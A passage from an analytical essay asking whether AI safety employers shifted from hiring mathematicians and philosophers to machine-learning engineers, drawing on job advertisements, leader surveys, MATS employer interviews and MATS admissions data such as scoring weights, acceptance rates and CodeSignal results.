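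Advertisements that lead to several hires shift the figure in the opposite direction. UK AISI's *Research Scientist* advertisement for its Strategic Awareness unit covers several roles at every level of seniority. If each UK AISI advertisement led to two hires and every other employer's led to one, software engineering would make up 27% of public-sector jobs. It would therefore be more careful to record the number of positions wherever the employer gives it, and to merge repeated advertisements for the same position.

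### Recovering the years before 2023

Old advertisements survive in archived careers pages, employers' blogs, mailing lists and forum posts. Researchers could use them to build the missing part of the series, starting from a list of employers that includes those now closed. Copies of the board itself also survive, including an 80,000 Hours page, captured by a web-scanning service, that shows 264 openings in AI safety and policy. That figure counts the jobs open at one time, so researchers would need the capture date to place it on a timeline.

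Each position would get one row in a table, with its employer, date, salary and exact requirements. Coders would mark whether the employer asked for mathematical proof, philosophy, machine-learning experiments, software engineering, security or policy, and whether each was essential or desirable. Two people should code every advertisement independently, ideally with the date hidden, so that neither reads the expected trend into an ambiguous phrase. Their disagreements would also help correct the final shares for coding errors.

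Software could help if there were too many advertisements to read. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) wanted to search a very large set of US advertisements for jobs that involve building AI systems. Specialists first labelled 1,023 advertisements by hand. The researchers then wrote more than 60 labelling rules, some based on keywords and some on questions to a language model, and used them to label 50,000 more. They trained a simple statistical classifier on these 50,000 advertisements. In a test on 108 advertisements, the classifier found 43 of the 45 relevant jobs and wrongly included 7 of the other 63.

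Their most useful lesson for AI safety is to read the duties in each advertisement as well as the job title and list of skills. They classed 94% of advertisements for machine-learning engineers as AI development, but only 52% of those for data scientists. A title such as "research scientist" would probably be at least as ambiguous in AI safety. The field had so few employers before 2018 that two people could read every surviving advertisement from then.

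### Old and new advertisements compared

A few advertisements show what such coding could find and where it would be difficult. In February 2014, MIRI (2014) advertised for "math researchers to make progress on Friendly AI theory", where Friendly AI meant advanced AI that reliably benefits people. The same notice advertised for a grants manager, a science writer and an executive assistant. A count of job types would record only one research role out of four, although people remember MIRI as an institute of mathematicians.

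The next surviving MIRI research advertisement considered here, *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016), is harder to classify. MIRI wanted someone to develop theorem provers (programs that construct mathematical proofs) that could reason about programs like themselves. Applicants needed experience with functional programming, preferably in a language such as Agda, Coq or Lean. The job was theoretical but required programming, so classifying it only as "mathematician" or only as "engineer" would leave out half of what MIRI wanted.

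In April 2015, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford advertised for a research fellow in AI safety in a notice that Dewey sent to a mailing list (Dewey, 2015, *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute*). The post was in the Faculty of Philosophy, but the notice did not name philosophy as a qualification. It required a degree in mathematics, computer science, statistics or another relevant subject, and the ability to work with the results and methods of computer science. Expertise in machine learning was "desirable but not required". An undated FHI notice for four research posts, at least one of them in AI strategy, lists philosophy as the last of five possible backgrounds, after computer science, mathematics, economics and technology policy. These notices support the mathematical half of the 2014 claim more than the philosophical half.

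In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), the AI Security Institute recruited for a team that studies whether people can still reliably test and monitor advanced models. Applications closed in June 2026. Research scientists needed "hands-on research experience with large language models" and had to be able to write code for machine-learning experiments. Engineers had to be able to write production-quality Python. Both had to be able to supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and check the quality of their work. The institute did not ask for a degree.

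| Research post | Mathematics or logic | Machine learning | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 | Sought | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FHI, 2015 | One of several accepted degrees | Desirable | Not mentioned |
| MIRI, 2016 | Central to the project | Not mentioned | Required |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Not mentioned | Required | Required |

The table fits the popular claim, but it was always likely to, because it compares employers that do different work. UK AISI's team exists to examine trained models, which MIRI did not do in 2014. Advertisements from the same employer at different dates are better evidence of a change in demand.

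The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the best example. By October 2020, it was hiring for both theoretical work, such as models of causal influence, and experimental work, including training deep-learning models (Future of Humanity Institute, 2020). Another FHI advertisement, undated but probably later than 2015, described an ideal candidate who had contributed to publications in machine learning or a closely related field, though FHI would still consider exceptional people from mathematics, physics and other nearby subjects. Machine learning seems to have gone from an optional extra to the expected background at this one employer. However, the two posts may not have been equally senior, and a couple of advertisements are not enough to measure the change.

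MIRI, the employer most closely associated with the start of the story, went from recruiting mathematicians to software engineers to governance researchers. In a December 2017 note on its *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*, it sought highly skilled engineers to work full time. In its *2018 update our new research directions*, MIRI argued at length for software engineers to join, but added that anyone unexcited by logical inductors or functional decision theory, two of its theoretical ideas, probably wouldn't like the new work either. It wanted engineers to work on much the same theoretical problems using software and experiments. Since summer 2023 it has concentrated on communication and AI governance, according to a reposted advertisement, *Technical Governance Researcher*, and its *Careers* page now recruits for its technical governance team. MIRI did move away from mathematics,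 but to governance rather than to where the claim says the field ended up.

The AI companies' advertisements have emphasised experimental work heavily for some time. *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* sought machine-learning engineers and researchers for an OpenAI team when GPT-3 was the company's main language model. OpenAI's more recent *Technical Lead, Safety Research* asks for at least four years in AI safety, a degree in computer science, machine learning or a related field, and deep-learning or engineering expertise. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment* describes a job in which scientists "design, implement, and empirically validate" safety methods.

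A reposted advertisement for Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Alignment* invites "empirical, conceptual, or theoretical research" and treats a doctorate in mathematics, physics or machine learning as an advantage. A researcher classifying the advertisement only by its main skill would miss that a mathematician could get the job.

### Requirements, pay and unadvertised jobs

Employers often list more than they need. UK AISI, for example, told people unsure whether they met its criteria to apply anyway, and did not expect candidates to have all the additional experience it listed. Treating every item as a requirement would therefore overstate the institute's demand for specialised machine-learning skills.

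This problem gets worse over time as advertisements get longer, because almost any skill will appear in more of them even if employers value it no more than before. UK AISI listed 13 criteria for a research scientist, compared with about six in FHI's 2015 notice. Coding only essential requirements would reduce the problem, but it would still miss skills that employers leave out because they take them for granted. Żurek's tags have the same weakness, since the board's staff record only the most important skills for each job.

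Many advertisements include salaries, which are harder to inflate and could help show whether demand for a skill has grown faster than its supply. FHI offered £30,434 to £37,394 in 2015, while UK AISI expected to pay £85,000 to £95,000 for most hires to its model transparency team. About half of the UK AISI figure is a technical allowance on top of base salary. Inflation and the difference between university and government pay account for some of the gap, so a proper test would compare pay for theorists and engineers at the same employer in the same year.

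A more serious problem is that many jobs are never advertised. The 2014 MIRI notice told mathematicians to apply for a research workshop rather than directly for the position. MIRI could then hire several people, or none, without advertising again. If theorists are more likely to find work through personal contacts, advertisements will understate demand for them. Suppose employers create 10 theory jobs and advertise 5 of them, and create 90 engineering jobs and advertise 81. Theory would be 10% of the jobs but less than 6% of the advertisements.

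Brenton, of 80,000 Hours, wrote that its job board misses unadvertised roles, many openings at early-stage organisations and jobs that people design for themselves. Senior jobs are probably missing more often than junior ones. Employers frequently tell the board's staff they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but they may not advertise those positions. Barnes (2025) avoided this gap in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* by asking leaders directly about their needs.

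### What the wider labour market can add

Lightcast, a labour-analytics company, collects online job advertisements from across the economy and records the employer, title and skills in each. Its US data go back to 2010, long before Żurek's series begins. In *By Degree(s)*, Galeano, Hodge and Ruder (2025) searched 427.6 million of these advertisements for 349 AI skills. The share requiring at least one of these skills rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to 1.7% in 2024. In computer and mathematical occupations, it rose from 1.6% to 12.3%.

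Employers' demand for machine-learning skills rose throughout computing over the same period, which provides a useful benchmark for AI safety. A similar rise among safety employers might reflect the tools that technical workers now use as much as changing views about how to make AI safe.

The data are much less useful for measuring AI safety itself. The 349 skills include speech recognition and Apache Spark, a tool for processing large datasets. Lightcast's *Emerging skills in AI jobs* (2026) uses more than 400 skills in ten groups. The group closest to safety is "AI ethics", and the others include robotics and autonomous driving. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which also uses Lightcast data, explains that the definition covers ethics and governance as well as technical work, and that the list of skills changes every year. An upward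 trend could therefore come partly from a longer list.

The number of AI job advertisements counted can depend heavily on the definition used. Rathinam and Kinoshita used a classifier to identify 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs between January 2010 and February 2026. An earlier method from their research centre, which counted whole occupations, gave a total of 80 million in the same data.

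AI safety is also far too small to affect these totals. The 80,000 Hours job board listed about 1,260 AI-related jobs in 2024, while Galeano and colleagues counted nearly 628,000 US advertisements requiring an AI skill. Even if every job on the board were in the United States and required an AI skill, they would make up 0.2% of those advertisements. The board's listings could triple, or switch entirely from theory to engineering, without visibly changing the national trend.

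Researchers could get more from Lightcast by ignoring its AI categories and searching for known safety employers by name. They could then code the full text of each advertisement the same way they coded the archived ones, and check how many advertisements the archives had missed. They would still need other sources for Britain, where FHI was based and UK AISI now hires, and for jobs that employers never advertised online.

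## What employers say in interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys can reveal demand for people whom employers would never advertise for. The surveys also go back to 2016, further than the job-board data. But 80,000 Hours designed the early ones to advise members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and most of the leaders it surveyed worked on something other than AI.

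### Surveys from 2016 to 2019

The earliest source, 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), covers 16 organisations in August 2016. Respondents chose from six kinds of role, such as generalist researcher or web developer, with no option for mathematicians or AI researchers. Two respondents mentioned such people in their comments, but 80,000 Hours counted "Math and AI researchers" together, so the result does not show which they wanted.

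The next two surveys, both by 80,000 Hours, asked separately about the skills that respondents' own organisations needed and the skills that the movement as a whole needed. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed 38 people. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) asked 37 people nearly the same question and let them pick up to six skills for the next five years. The table gives the number of people who chose each skill.

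| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning or AI | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Other mathematics or statistics | 10 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Software development | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In 2017, leaders wanted mathematicians and statisticians for their own organisations about as often as they wanted machine-learning specialists. For the whole movement, they favoured machine-learning specialists by 14 to 1. Leaders presumably know their own hiring needs best, so their answers about their own organisations are better evidence of demand. However, some of the ten who wanted mathematicians and statisticians for their own organisations may have wanted statisticians to evaluate charities.

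The rise in machine learning between the two years is also weak evidence of a trend. The 2018 sample included one person each from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, none of which appears in the 2017 list. Those three people could account for all of the increase from 9 to 11 and part of the increase from 14 to 19.

In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism sent the same question to 56 people and received 33 replies. After it adjusted for sample size, mentions of mathematics and statistics had fallen by 6, which implies a drop from about 11 to 5 across both columns. Machine learning was not among the skills that changed most. The centre warned that some of the differences might be due to new respondents. The numbers are also small enough that a few people's answers could account for all of the differences.

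Philosophy came last in both 2017 and 2018, which 80,000 Hours attributed to a glut of philosophy graduates in the movement. A question about what an organisation needs more of measures demand minus supply, so an institute that employs eight philosophers and has fifty good applicants for its next post would not list philosophy. The low scores therefore do not show that employers had stopped using philosophers, and 80,000 Hours pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute was still hiring them in 2017. The scores do suggest that these leaders no longer found philosophers scarce by 2017, if they ever had.

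In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 25 leaders to rate the value of recruiting people with various skills. Philosophical training still came last, averaging 3.0 out of 7, while leadership averaged 6.8. These ratings cannot be added to the earlier series because respondents rated every skill instead of choosing six, and the organisers had invited them mainly to discuss funding and the movement's public image.

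### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In early 2024, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues interviewed AI safety employers for MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. They held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts.

"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" sorts the people employers wanted into three types. A Connector creates new research directions by linking theory to current experiments. An Iterator runs experiments quickly, usually within an existing direction, and uses each result to choose the next one. An Amplifier understands enough of the technical work to manage its people and projects.

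| Kind of organisation | Preference in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators over Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators over machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers over Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators over Connectors |

Academics also mostly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than companies and small organisations did. The bottom row describes funders instead of employers. Funders said they would prefer more proposals within a few established research directions, so the interviewers inferred that funders wanted Iterators.

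The study supports part of the popular claim. Interviewees at AI companies most wanted to hire experienced Iterators with a strong machine-learning background, and nearly every job there required excellent software development skills. yams and colleagues also saw few opportunities for theorists whose work did not build on current AI methods.

The three types do not correspond to mathematicians, engineers and managers. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, so low demand for Connectors is not the same as low demand for theory. Small organisations ranked Iterators above machine-learning engineers, which makes sense only if the two differ, but one of the interviewers told a reader that research engineering is largely an Iterator's job. The study therefore does not settle whether a preference for Iterators is a preference for engineers.

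The ranking also doesn't show how many people of each type employers would hire. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected in the comments that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager, and that research engineers mattered more than the study implied. The interviewer answered that one manager allows a team to hire five to ten more Iterators. A team could therefore rank Amplifiers first and still make them only 9% to 17% of its hires. The interviewer added that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors, which is about 81% Iterators, 16% Amplifiers and 2% to 3% Connectors. Such figures would be far more useful than a ranking for estimating composition, but the study does not tabulate them.

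Another reader thought that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need was like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The comparison is good because most small safety organisations formed around one Connector's ideas. If 20 such organisations each had one Connector and four Iterators, and each wanted to hire another Iterator, Connectors would be 20% of the staff but none of the stated demand. The interviewers replied that they had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations.

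A deeper objection is that the types may not reflect real differences between people, and yams and colleagues concede much of this. They write that abilities converge with experience, that few people fit a single type, and that experienced Iterators often do well in Connector roles. They left many influential researchers out of their examples because their careers didn't clearly fit any type. If Iterators can become Connectors as they gain experience, a rise in demand for Connectors might only mean employers want more senior staff.

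Nobody has published a test of how often people agree when they independently sort the same CVs into these types. Until someone does, the types are reasonable terms to use with employers but poor categories for counting staff.

### Two studies, but not yet a trend

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Interviewees' predictions in 2024 had shown no consistent pattern.

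It is tempting to treat the two studies as the first two points of a time series, but several things changed between them.

| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 31 | 23 |
| Scope | Technical research, with governance left out of the results | Mostly technical research, with some governance |
| Definition of a Connector | Links theory to current experiments | Creates entirely new research paradigms |
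| Form of the result | A ranking for each kind of organisation | An overall summary |

The change of definition matters most. Someone who links existing theory to experiments is a Connector in the first study but perhaps not in the second, so employers could seem to have changed their minds when only the definition changed. Outsiders also cannot tell how many organisations took part both times, because the interviews were anonymous.

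Teichman calls his report "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and doesn't say how many interviewees made up the "majority". If 13 of the 23 interviewees spoke for technical organisations, for example, a majority could be as few as 7, and would no longer be one if a single interviewee had answered differently.

When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not explicitly assessed them. His impression was that the types were still useful, but that AI companies now wanted something closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator. He suggested checking his predictions in two years, around the end of 2027.

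The two sources show at most that technical employers favoured Iterators on both occasions. They do not show whether that preference grew or shrank, and they begin ten years after the supposed era of mathematicians and philosophers. MATS could track the preference over time by returning to the same organisations, using the same definitions and asking each for numbers. In the meantime, its admissions cannot serve as an independent check, because yams and colleagues concluded that MATS should favour Iterators when choosing fellows.

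The interviews cover governance employers even less well, though governance may make up almost as much of the workforce as technical research. The 2024 interviewers thought they had too little material on these employers to report, and Teichman spoke to only a few. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published sources, Żurek found that the most comprehensive public account of governance hiring dated from 2023.

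### What employers want and whom they hire

Barnes and Benjamin Todd's 2025 survey of 38 leaders produced a very different list of needs. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, employers struggled most to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI issues. The list includes neither machine-learning engineers nor mathematicians. Barnes gives no counts and does not quote the questions, so the order and strength of these needs are unknown.

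This is consistent with the job advertisements, in which research was the most common skill. Employers can hire many researchers easily but spend a year searching for one chief of staff. Teichman's interviewees described that kind of market, with many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. They also said the main gap in governance was direct experience of government, which agrees with Barnes's result.

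Employers may also never hire for the needs they report. Some large organisations told Teichman that they could have absorbed more people but that internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from growing. AI companies often move engineers from other teams into jobs building safety methods into their products. An outsider looking at new hires would miss this demand.

What employers say they want is hard to compare with the jobs people take, as the example of Amplifiers shows. Employers asked for them in 2024, but Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that relatively few of the programme's alumni had taken such roles. Employers may have wanted Amplifiers less than they claimed, but it is at least as likely that they found them elsewhere. The 2024 interviewers noted that organisations often hire Amplifiers with little background in AI safety, while MATS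 mainly selects researchers.

How leaders say they choose staff can also differ from what they say they need. In the 2018 survey, they said they hired mostly for general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement, and showed less interest in specific skills. An employer that asks for a machine-learning expert might therefore hire a clever physicist. Surveys could detect this by asking each employer what skills its last five hires had when they arrived, as well as what it wants from its next five.

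### What counts as engineering now

Employers might have wanted different abilities from machine-learning engineers in different years even if they had always asked for them in the same words. Some AI company teams told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in the three years since about 2022. They were moving towards coding agents, AI systems that can build a whole software feature on their own. Senior engineers used these agents much better than junior ones because they noticed badly designed code and corrected it. Juniors often accepted the output, which someone later had to rewrite.

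Selection methods have changed in the same way. In 2024, yams and colleagues suggested that, of two people with the same score on CodeSignal, an automated programming test, the one who finished faster was the better Iterator. A commenter at the time might have expected coding speed to remain valuable.

In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that their safety team at Google DeepMind mostly cares how productive an engineer is with strong coding agents. Candidates may use agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects that most who choose not to will fail.

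Hiring managers at more than ten organisations described similar needs in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They wanted engineers who could make good decisions about how to structure complex systems and turn vague requirements into working software. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, combined several employers' answers into each hiring profile, so no single employer necessarily wanted both abilities.

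Kidd has also argued that coding agents are lowering the engineering barrier to AI research, according to the summary of another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Teichman concluded that automation may raise the bar for people. Both can be right, because if agents let almost anyone run a basic experiment, employers have less reason to pay for that ability and more reason to look for people who can choose the experiment and tell whether the code is sound.

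The label "machine-learning engineering" is unreliable for measuring change because the work it describes can shift from writing code to directing and checking it. If the label appeared in 40% of advertisements in both 2022 and 2026, a chart would show no change despite such a shift. If the share fell to 30%, employers might be doing as much engineering as before with fewer people. Researchers could avoid some of this confusion by recording writing code, checking it, designing experiments and choosing research questions as separate tasks.

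A shift towards judgement would not return the field to its supposed starting point. Teichman's interviewees found "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, the hardest skill to find, but he does not report that they wanted more mathematicians or philosophers. Farquhar and Shah's team chooses much of its work through conceptual arguments about future AI systems, but it still expects its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers.

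## Whom training programmes admit

Training programmes often admit people before any employer in AI safety has hired them, so their intakes could reflect a change in demand for skills before the workforce as a whole does. But intakes also depend on who applies and which researchers offer to supervise, and a change in either can look like a change in what employers want.

MATS, the fellowship that did the employer interviews, has published a lot about its admissions. Its first programme ran in the winter of 2021–22, so its records can show how newcomers changed during the rise of large language models, but not what employers wanted in 2014.

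### Mentors before fellows

MATS chooses its mentors first, then looks for fellows to suit them. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, says this is mainly because mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. The mix of fellows therefore depends on the mix of mentors. If MATS replaced a theorist with an experimenter, the next cohort would probably include more engineers, even if the applicants and the other mentors' requirements stayed the same.

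The programme initially focused on alignment theory. It was originally called ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran it, wanted to "increase the number of people working on alignment theory". The researcher Evan Hubinger supervised everyone in the first trial. SERI announced six mentors for summer 2022, including the theorists John Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong. It named 17 mentors for the following winter, including Soares, who wrote MIRI's reading guide, and Vanessa Kosoy.

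The latest list, in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, looks very different. It names the streams for winter 2027, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. There are 37 streams under the Empirical track and 6 under Theory, with 4 under both. Of these 39 streams, only the Alignment Research Center's and Richard Ngo's are under Theory alone. Counting streams is a crude measure because some have many more places than others, and Anthropic's whole group of mentors counts as one stream.

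In 2022 SERI's ideal applicant had done technical research in a field such as machine learning, computer science, mathematics, physics or neuroscience, so the early intake was not limited to mathematicians. The lists show a clearer change in what fellows came to work on than in what they had studied.

MATS also plans the mix of research areas its fellows work in. Rocket and colleagues worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might accidentally steer the whole field, since the programme took about 60 fellows when they estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. In winter 2023–24, 52% of the fellows' presentations were on interpretability. The staff decided to reduce that share and to support governance mentors. For the following winter, MATS had 12 advisors review mentor applications. A fall in interpretability among later fellows could therefore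 reflect MATS's staff and advisors wanting more variety, even if employers' demand for interpretability researchers had not fallen.

### Better fellows or better engineers

In late 2025 Kidd wrote that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought it obvious that the typical fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of a programme, half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. They might be better machine-learning researchers, but he thought they contributed less to the field than the early fellows had.

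Kidd answered that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. It accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

Habryka replied that the falling acceptance rate was part of his worry. When places are scarcer, applicants have more reason to learn what the selectors look for, so a programme can become harder to enter and worse at finding the people it wants. He was right on this point, because an acceptance rate measures competition for places, not anyone's skills.

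The rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. Kidd's 4.3% is a share of everyone who submitted the first form. Among those who completed every stage, the rate is about 7%. Rocket and colleagues reported a rate of 15% among 429 applicants for winter 2023–24 but didn't say how they counted applicants.

Kidd also cited steady rises in mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, the programming test, although he had no charts ready. Habryka guessed that ratings were rising because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill. Kidd basically agreed and considered this a strength of the programme. He thought Habryka was seeing a move from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas. The average fellow now spent much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier.

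The two men therefore agree that the intake changed but disagree about whether the change was good. Their agreement is the best evidence on composition in the exchange, since one of them runs MATS and the other wishes it had gone a different way. Kidd added that the share of fellows who were strong Connectors, people who open up new research directions, seemed to have fallen, although their number had generally grown along with the programme.

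A MATS mentor who joined the discussion judged fellows less by whether they worried about catastrophe than by whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. He had seen mostly shallow projects at the latest poster session, but he thought fellows had good reason to avoid deeper ones, because their careers benefit most from work that others can easily assess. If he is right, counting projects by topic would understate how many fellows were interested in theory.

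Habryka asked whether anyone had broken the ratings down by mentor, which would be a good test. Suppose theorists rate their fellows 6.5 out of 10 on average and experimenters rate theirs 7.5. If the share of theorists among mentors falls from half to a fifth, the overall average rises from 7.0 to 7.3, even though neither group's ratings have changed. Similarly, a change in who works in a field can shift the field's average opinion even if no individual changes their mind.

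Overall averages are available in MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of the programme's admissions dated 10 May 2026. It has no named author and is not on MATS's website, so its figures need checking. Its count of 126 offers for summer 2026 is consistent with the 120 fellows announced on MATS's *Summer 2026* page, and its acceptance rate of 5.7% is within the 4–7% range that MATS gives prospective applicants. These matches support the totals but not the finer detail, and in several places the text contradicts the tables.

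According to the MATS analysis *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, mentors gave fellows an average rating of 7.20 in summer 2024, 7.34 the next winter, 7.16 in summer 2025 and 7.52 in winter 2026. Kidd wrote before the last cohort started, and the first three averages do not rise steadily, though he may have been thinking of earlier cohorts. Flat ratings would fit Kidd's view if mentors had become more demanding as fellows improved, but would fit Habryka's equally well if mentors had become less demanding.

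### What the scoring formula rewards

Until 2025 each stream reviewed its own applicants. In summer 2026 MATS reviewed them centrally for the first time, and for the Empirical track it combined their marks into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

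Machine-learning engineering accounts for 17.5% of the total (0.35 × 0.50), software engineering for 10.5% and mathematics for 7%. A language model marked the applications against written criteria, and the highest-scoring ones went on to the mentors.

MATS also adjusted the mark for research skills according to how relevant the applicant's experience was to the streams they had applied to. It multiplied the mark by 1.0 if the experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. This rule probably matters more to a mathematician than the 7% weight on machine-learning engineering. Someone with full marks for research skills would lose 20 points out of 100 under the lowest multiplier, so a brilliant number theorist applying to test language models could lose more for having worked on a distant subject than for being unable to train a model.

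*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, by an earlier applicant, gives a similar impression of the mentors themselves. In interviews for summer 2024, the applicant found that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests counted for much more than other experience. Mentors asked little about the applicant's software engineering or a more conceptual paper on deception by AI.

The weights reflect the staff's judgement of what mentors want. The MATS analysis *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compares them with the weights that would best predict which applicants mentors ranked (put on their list of people to accept).

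| Attribute | Weight MATS chose | Weight that best predicts ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 50% | 57% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

The comparison is weak evidence that mentors prefer mathematicians to machine-learning engineers, because it covers only 480 people who had already passed the first filter, of whom mentors ranked 65. Anyone who passed with a low mark for machine-learning engineering must have done well on something else, often research, so the skill can look useless in this group even if mentors value it highly. The fitted weights also predict rankings only slightly better than the original ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

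When the MATS analysis *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* divides the streams into families, machine-learning engineering counts in an applicant's favour in all three of the large ones. Mathematics has by far the strongest effect in interpretability, with a coefficient of 1.16 against 0.23 for machine-learning engineering. In control research the largest coefficient is for software engineering, at 0.49. (The text describes control mentors as strongly averse to mathematics, but the table gives a small positive coefficient of 0.15.)

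The result for interpretability is only a hint, because it rests on at most 41 people whom mentors ranked. It is still relevant because the headcounts cannot show how many interpretability researchers do mainly mathematical work. If mentors in that area look for mathematicians, treating all their fellows as engineers would understate the demand for mathematics.

### Tracks and offers

Applicants tick the research tracks that interest them and may tick several. The counts below come from the MATS analysis *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and the percentages in the last column are calculated from them.

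| Track ticked | Applied | Reached mentors | Ranked | Offered a place | Offers per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% |

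People who ticked Theory received 36 of the 126 offers, or 29%. The share of theorists in the cohort may be much lower, because 107 of those with offers ticked Empirical, so at least 17 people must have ticked both. Between 0 and 19 people, or at most 15%, ticked Theory without Empirical. One applicant for autumn 2026 ticked both and thought this typical of people interested in technical work (*My MATS 11.0 application experience*).

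Mentors ranked a third of the Theory applicants who reached them, compared with 23% of the Empirical ones. But only 48% of the ranked Theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73% of the ranked Empirical ones. Theory mentors may have found more people they liked than they had places for. If so, the small number of theorists in the cohort reflects a shortage of places more than a lack of good mathematicians. This is impossible to confirm because some people in the Theory row also applied to empirical mentors. A better record would show which stream made each offer.

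MATS's public track descriptions are firmer evidence of what it wants, since they are instructions to applicants. For autumn 2026, MATS sought "fellows whose primary tool is ML engineering" for the Empirical track, which it calls its largest. It gave educational background and seniority less weight in that track than in others. For the Theory track, MATS asked for "serious mathematical maturity" and said strong candidates had come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. One agent foundations mentor described a good fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill".

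A track does not always imply one skill. The stream led by Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who study how neural networks represent the world, is listed under both Theory and Empirical and accepts applicants who are strong in either mathematical modelling or machine-learning engineering.

Smaller programmes still recruit mathematicians directly. Dovetail, the agent foundations group, advertised a ten-week fellowship in graduate-level mathematics in 2026 for roughly four to six people, after receiving a grant to expand. That is far fewer than the 107 people in the Empirical row, but comparable to the number of researchers MIRI employed in 2014.

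### Testing for code

In winter 2023–24, MATS began testing the programming skills of applicants to its empirical streams, using CodeSignal. The test measured general programming ability, not machine learning experience. MATS could afford to test only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants. Rocket and colleagues report that 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants, and that staff planned to test more people next time.

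The MATS analysis *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* follows the scores through the next three winter and summer cohorts up to early 2026, leaving out summer 2024. When an applicant MATS judged good enough is paired at random with one it did not, the first had the higher score between 70% and 78% of the time. Among fellows, however, the scores had almost no relation to the ratings their mentors later gave them. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

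Mentors may still need good programmers. Most fellows had done well on the test, so their scores varied little, and those who got in with low scores presumably had other strengths. Both would hide a real connection between test scores and ratings. Ratings are also hard to predict from anything in an application. The MATS analysis *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined test scores, education and reviewers' marks, which together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the same three cohorts. Its text gives the figure as below 25% for every cohort, which is true only of the first.

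The test matters for measuring composition mainly because it shows how selection rules can affect the results. If MATS gave the test to a quarter of applicants one year and to all of them the next, its fellows' average score would probably rise, even if mentors wanted the same people. For winter 2027, MATS requires Empirical applicants to take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, with three to five hours for the coding part. Applicants to the other tracks don't take them, so future scores will cover only Empirical applicants.

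### Degrees are not fields

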